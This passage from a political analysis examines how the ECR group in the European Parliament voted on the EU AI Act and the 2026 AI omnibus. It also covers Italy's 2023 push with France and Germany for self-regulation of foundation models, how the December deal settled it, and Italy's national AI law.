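The index is 1 when everyone votes the same way and 0 when the group splits evenly between for, against and abstaining. Abstentions count as votes, but absences do not. In March 2024, 38 ECR members voted in favour and 21 voted against or abstained, so the index was (38 − 21 ÷ 2) ÷ 59, or about 0.47.

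| Group and vote | Largest bloc | Other votes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECR, March 2024 | 38 for | 21 | 0.47 |
| EPP, March 2024 | 153 for | 5 | 0.95 |
| ECR, March 2026 | 74 for | 0 | 1.00 |
| ECR, June 2026 | 62 abstaining | 13 | 0.74 |
| EPP, June 2026 | 167 for | 1 | 0.99 |

The ECR was the least united of Parliament's seven groups in the March 2024 vote, followed by The Left, which scored 0.59 for unity. In June 2026 the ECR ranked in the middle, almost level with Renew (0.76) and well above the Patriots (0.49).

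The index measures how united the group was, but not which way it voted. The ECR was more united in June 2026 than in March 2024, but it was united around abstaining. In the vote between those two, it was completely united in favour. Three votes are too few to establish a trend.

Only 22 of the 74 ECR members who voted in March 2026 had also voted on the AI Act as ECR members two years earlier, so new members may account for much of the change. Of those 22, 16 had supported the Act, 5 had abstained and 1, Weimers, had opposed it. All 22 supported the omnibus amendments. Many of the ECR members who had doubted the Act were no longer among the group's voters in March 2026, including the three Dutch members who had opposed it and the four Vox members.

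### Whether the group's votes changed the result

Both laws would still have passed if every ECR member who voted in favour or abstained had voted against them.

If the 38 ECR members who voted for the AI Act and the 13 who abstained had voted against it, it would still have passed, by 485 votes to 97 instead of 523 to 46. If the ECR members who supported the omnibus or abstained had voted against it, the result would have been 410 to 132. Even all 81 ECR members voting against the omnibus could not have stopped it.

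| Law | Actual result | With every voting ECR member against |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, March 2024 | 523 to 46 | 485 to 97 |
| AI omnibus, June 2026 | 423 to 57 | 410 to 132 |

The ECR could not have stopped the omnibus even by allying with the other dissatisfied groups. If all 174 members who abstained, across all groups, had voted against it, it would still have passed by 423 votes to 231. The EPP, S&D and Renew supplied 338 of the 423 votes in favour.

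The size of the majority also helps to explain the abstention. The committees had backed the deal overwhelmingly two weeks before the plenary vote, so the group could be fairly sure that the law would pass without its votes. ECR members could show their dissatisfaction and still get the longer deadlines. Müller did not give this as a reason in the remarks Agence Europe reported, and the group might have voted differently if the result had been in doubt.

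## What governments led by ECR parties did: Italy and the rules for foundation models

ECR members had too few votes to stop either law in Parliament, but late in 2023 a government led by one of their parties helped put the AI Act in doubt. Italy, under Giorgia Meloni of Brothers of Italy, joined France and Germany in opposing binding rules for foundation models. The Council adopts such laws by qualified majority, and four governments can block a law if their countries have more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had about 47%, so they needed only one more government to block the Act.

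### How the dispute developed

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their intended use and contained little about models with many uses. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, suggested rules for such models whatever their use, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. ChatGPT came out that November, and Parliament's mandate of June 2023 included duties for the developers of all foundation models.

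By autumn 2023 the negotiators were moving towards a tiered compromise promoted by Spain, which then chaired the Council. It would have given all developers basic transparency and documentation duties, with heavier duties for models used at scale, as Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* describes.

On 30 October Adolfo Urso, Italy's industry minister and a member of Brothers of Italy, hosted his German and French counterparts, Robert Habeck and Bruno Le Maire, in Rome. In their joint statement, the three ministers welcomed the progress of the AI Act but asked for an innovation-friendly law without unnecessary burdens on companies (Italian Embassy in Paris, *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull’intelligenza artificiale*). Habeck added that rules should apply where the use of AI creates specific risks.

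The talks broke down soon afterwards. France and Germany wanted the planned rules for foundation models withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a negotiating meeting early in response (IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*). On 10 November the news site Euractiv reported that the whole law was at risk. It said the opposition came from France, with support from Germany and Italy, so Italy seems to have joined the campaign rather than started it.

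The three governments sent their joint proposal to the other negotiators around 18 November. An unnamed Parliament official called it "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The next day, the Commission offered a softer compromise whose only extra requirement for the most powerful models was a non-binding code of conduct. Technical talks on 27 November still made no progress on the issue, Agence Europe reported in *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models*.

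### What the three governments proposed

Italy, France and Germany set out their proposal in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a two-page "non-paper", which is an informal document that governments use in negotiations. They accepted that AI systems needed comprehensive regulation, but for foundation models they opposed "un-tested norms" and wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

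The mandatory element was a model card, a short document that every developer would have had to make available for each of its foundation models, explaining how the model worked, what it could do and what its limits were. As examples of its contents, the governments listed the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

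An AI governance body could have helped write guidelines and checked how developers applied the model cards. Companies would have had an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would have published suspected violations.

The governments wanted to begin with an observation period of unspecified length, without sanctions. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and did not correct the breaches, the EU could then have created a system of sanctions, after analysing the failures and assessing the likely effects.

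### The case for self-regulation and the replies

The governments mainly argued that the risks lie in how people use AI rather than in the technology itself. A general model can write advertising copy or rank job applicants, and only the second use is sensitive. On this view, the law should regulate the recruitment product. David Meyer gave a similar example in Fortune, in which the law would cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model beneath it (Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*).

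They also wanted to protect European developers. Habeck warned that very large companies could comply with the Act while smaller ones such as Germany's Aleph Alpha might struggle. Le Maire made a similar case for Mistral, a French start-up. Italy's motives are less well documented than its partners', because TIME named no Italian company with a comparable interest and Italy's representation in Brussels did not answer its questions in time. In public, Urso spoke in general terms about Europe's place in a technological revolution.

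European industry associations supported the push. DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) pointed out that only 8% of European companies used AI, against an EU target of 75% for 2030. The associations also objected to overlap with existing product laws, which the omnibus partly addressed in 2026.

The three governments also opposed a stricter tier for the largest models, although it would mostly have affected American companies. According to Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023), they feared that customers would trust smaller European developers less if those developers were exempt.

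Parliament's negotiators rejected the plan. Brando Benifei, the Socialist co-rapporteur, told the news agency ANSA that the most powerful models needed clear obligations backed by sanctions, and that the proposal gave companies no incentive to respect their own rules (Briganti, 2023, *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules*). He was willing to limit the rules to fewer models. Axel Voss of the EPP, who had complained of regulatory burdens in the AIDA report, also rejected the plan, arguing that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which was what Parliament was asking for.

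The most serious objection concerned companies that build products on someone else's model. A small firm selling recruitment software would have to meet the Act's requirements for accuracy and data quality but would have no control over how the model was trained. Italian researchers made this argument to their government in an open letter of 26 November, which the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed. *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi* (Giannotti, Pedreschi, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) argued that without rules for developers, Europe's small and medium-sized companies would bear the whole responsibility for complying, and that rules for the models would protect European industry.

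Model cards could have given such firms some of the information they needed, but developers would have written the cards themselves. In *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, said that developers already used model cards widely and that the cards could not replace independent testing. It also noted that X had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation.

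The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, did not entirely side with Parliament. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, it welcomed lighter treatment for start-ups and medium-sized developers. But it wanted outside assessments of very large models, because dominant providers would otherwise pass compliance work on to their customers. This position was close to the two-tier approach that Italy and its partners had rejected.

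### What Italy won and lost in the December deal

The last round of talks began on 6 December and ended late on 8 December. The table compares the three governments' proposal with the rules in the final Act.

| Issue | Joint proposal, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Codes of conduct | Binding duties, with codes of practice as one way to show compliance |
| Information | A model card for each model | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
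| Most powerful models | No separate tier | Extra duties to test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and ensure cybersecurity |
| Supervision | A governance body that could check model cards | The AI Office, which can demand information and evaluate models |
| Sanctions | None at first, perhaps later | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Italy and its partners lost on the central point, because the duties became binding and the Act itself provides for fines. They also had to accept two tiers of models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that very few models had reached in 2023.

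The governments won some concessions. The heavier duties do not apply to most developers, and open-source models below the upper tier are exempt from much of the documentation. Codes still have a role, but within a binding law. The Commission also had to wait a year, from August 2025 to August 2026, before it could fine developers of general-purpose models. That year resembles the observation period the governments had wanted, except that the power to fine began automatically and did not depend on repeated breaches.

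Any of these concessions is difficult to attribute to Italy in particular, because France and Germany had more prominent AI companies to defend and were more visible in the dispute. All 27 governments gave the agreed text preliminary approval in February 2024 (Brussels Signal's *‘Digital enforcer’ Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act*). Meloni's government accepted binding rules less than three months after opposing them.

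### Whether the ECR Group supported the proposal

The non-paper names three governments and no parliamentary group, and the ECR does not appear to have endorsed it publicly. The group had praised Parliament's June 2023 mandate, which contained the binding duties the governments opposed. Złotowski's 2022 amendment on general-purpose AI was closer to the governments' position, but he tabled it before ChatGPT existed, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in November 2023.

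The signatories had more in common as economies than politically. President Emmanuel Macron's party belonged to the liberal Renew group, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz led a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and liberals. ECR parties also led the governments of Czechia and Poland, though the Polish government was about to leave office. Neither country signed, but this does not mean that they disagreed, because the proposal came from the EU's three largest economies.

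Members of Parliament also took different positions from their own parties' ministers. Sergey Lagodinsky, who negotiated for the Greens in Parliament, was a German Green like Habeck, but he told Brussels Signal that self-regulation was not enough for the most capable systems. Benifei belonged to the same European political family as Scholz. The ECR's position in Parliament therefore cannot be inferred from Meloni's, just as the Greens' position cannot be inferred from Habeck's.

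### Italy's own AI law

Urso had said at the Rome meeting that Italy was also working on national rules. The government presented a bill in April 2024, but it was still stuck in parliament that November. In *La guerra nel centrodestra per il controllo dei media*, the commentator Razzante (2024) blamed the delay partly on disputes between parties. The Senate gave the bill final approval on 17 September 2025.

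The law supplements the AI Act. It requires parental consent before children under 14 can use AI systems, and it makes it a crime to harm someone by spreading deepfakes of them without their consent. Two government agencies, one for digital administration and one for cybersecurity, supervise AI in Italy, while the data protection authority keeps its powers.

The lower house also removed some restrictions from the bill, as the rapporteur, Senator Rosa, explained in the Italian Senate's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025). Public bodies would no longer have to run their AI systems on servers in Italy, and certain health research projects would no longer need an ethics committee to approve their use of data.

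Opposition senators mostly complained that the bill did too little. Susanna Camusso of the Democratic Party cited a report that only 4.7% of Italian companies with more than ten employees invested in AI, and criticised the lack of measures to train workers. Luigi Spagnolli, from a group representing regional minorities, thought it followed European guidance faithfully but was little more than a bureaucratic exercise.

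In July 2026, Italy's governing parties disagreed over facial recognition. A committee of the lower house postponed its opinion on a decree to apply the AI Act in Italy after its rapporteur, Cristina Rossello, raised concerns about the technology. She belongs to Forza Italia, Meloni's centre-right coalition partner and a member of the EPP. Rossello wanted clearer rules on collecting facial images, attention to the courts' role in authorising searches, and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. According to Il Foglio's *Tajani's 'fascists', the halt to facial recognition (and to Mantovano)* (2026), Brothers of Italy was unhappy with her concerns, and Alfredo Mantovano, an undersecretary in Meloni's office, was annoyed by the delay.

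Under the AI Act, police may use live facial recognition only where national law allows it, which leaves governments a choice. Brothers of Italy seems to have wanted fewer safeguards than Rossello did, whereas the ECR's negotiators, none of whom was Italian, had asked in 2022 and 2023 for tighter limits on police use.

### Governments and the postponement of the Act

Among governments led by ECR parties, Czechia made the clearest request for delay. At a ministers' meeting in Luxembourg in June 2025, its deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, proposed a further two-year delay for some parts of the Act that did not yet apply, as heise online's *AI Regulation* reported. He made the proposal five months before the Commission proposed a delay, and the delay he sought was longer than the one the omnibus later granted.

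Petr Fiala of the Civic Democrats was prime minister at the time, but a coalition partner from outside the ECR ran the industry ministry. Fiala's government left office in December 2025, so Czechia no longer had an ECR-led government when the Council approved the omnibus.

Politicians from the EPP family asked for much the same. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the Act confusing because it was to take effect without common standards, and argued for postponing it (Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?*). His government depended on the support of the Sweden Democrats, an ECR party, but his own party belongs to the EPP. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was also open to longer deadlines. In 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz went further and backed lighter rules for industrial AI, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as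 key compliance deadline looms*.

The positions of Italy and Belgium are less clear. Neither Meloni's government nor that of Bart De Wever, the N-VA politician who became Belgium's prime minister in February 2025, is known to have made a proposal as specific as the Czech one. De Wever governs with four other parties, including the Flemish socialists, so Belgium's position in the Council might not match his party's.

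### What a government's conduct shows about the group

Governments and MEPs from the same ECR parties did not always take the same position on the final AI Act. Fiala's government joined the other 26 in approving the text in February 2024, but the four Czech ECR MEPs abstained a month later. Meloni's government also approved the text, and all eight Italian ECR MEPs voted for it.

Ministers have to settle for what coalition partners and other governments will accept, and a country that blocks a law may need those governments' help on the next one. MEPs can abstain with little consequence when their votes will not decide the result. A government's conduct is therefore useful evidence of what its leading party will accept in office, but much weaker evidence of what that party's MEPs prefer, and weaker still of what a group with members from many countries prefers. Italy's part in the 2023 dispute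 is mainly evidence about Brothers of Italy, which was not yet the ECR's largest delegation.
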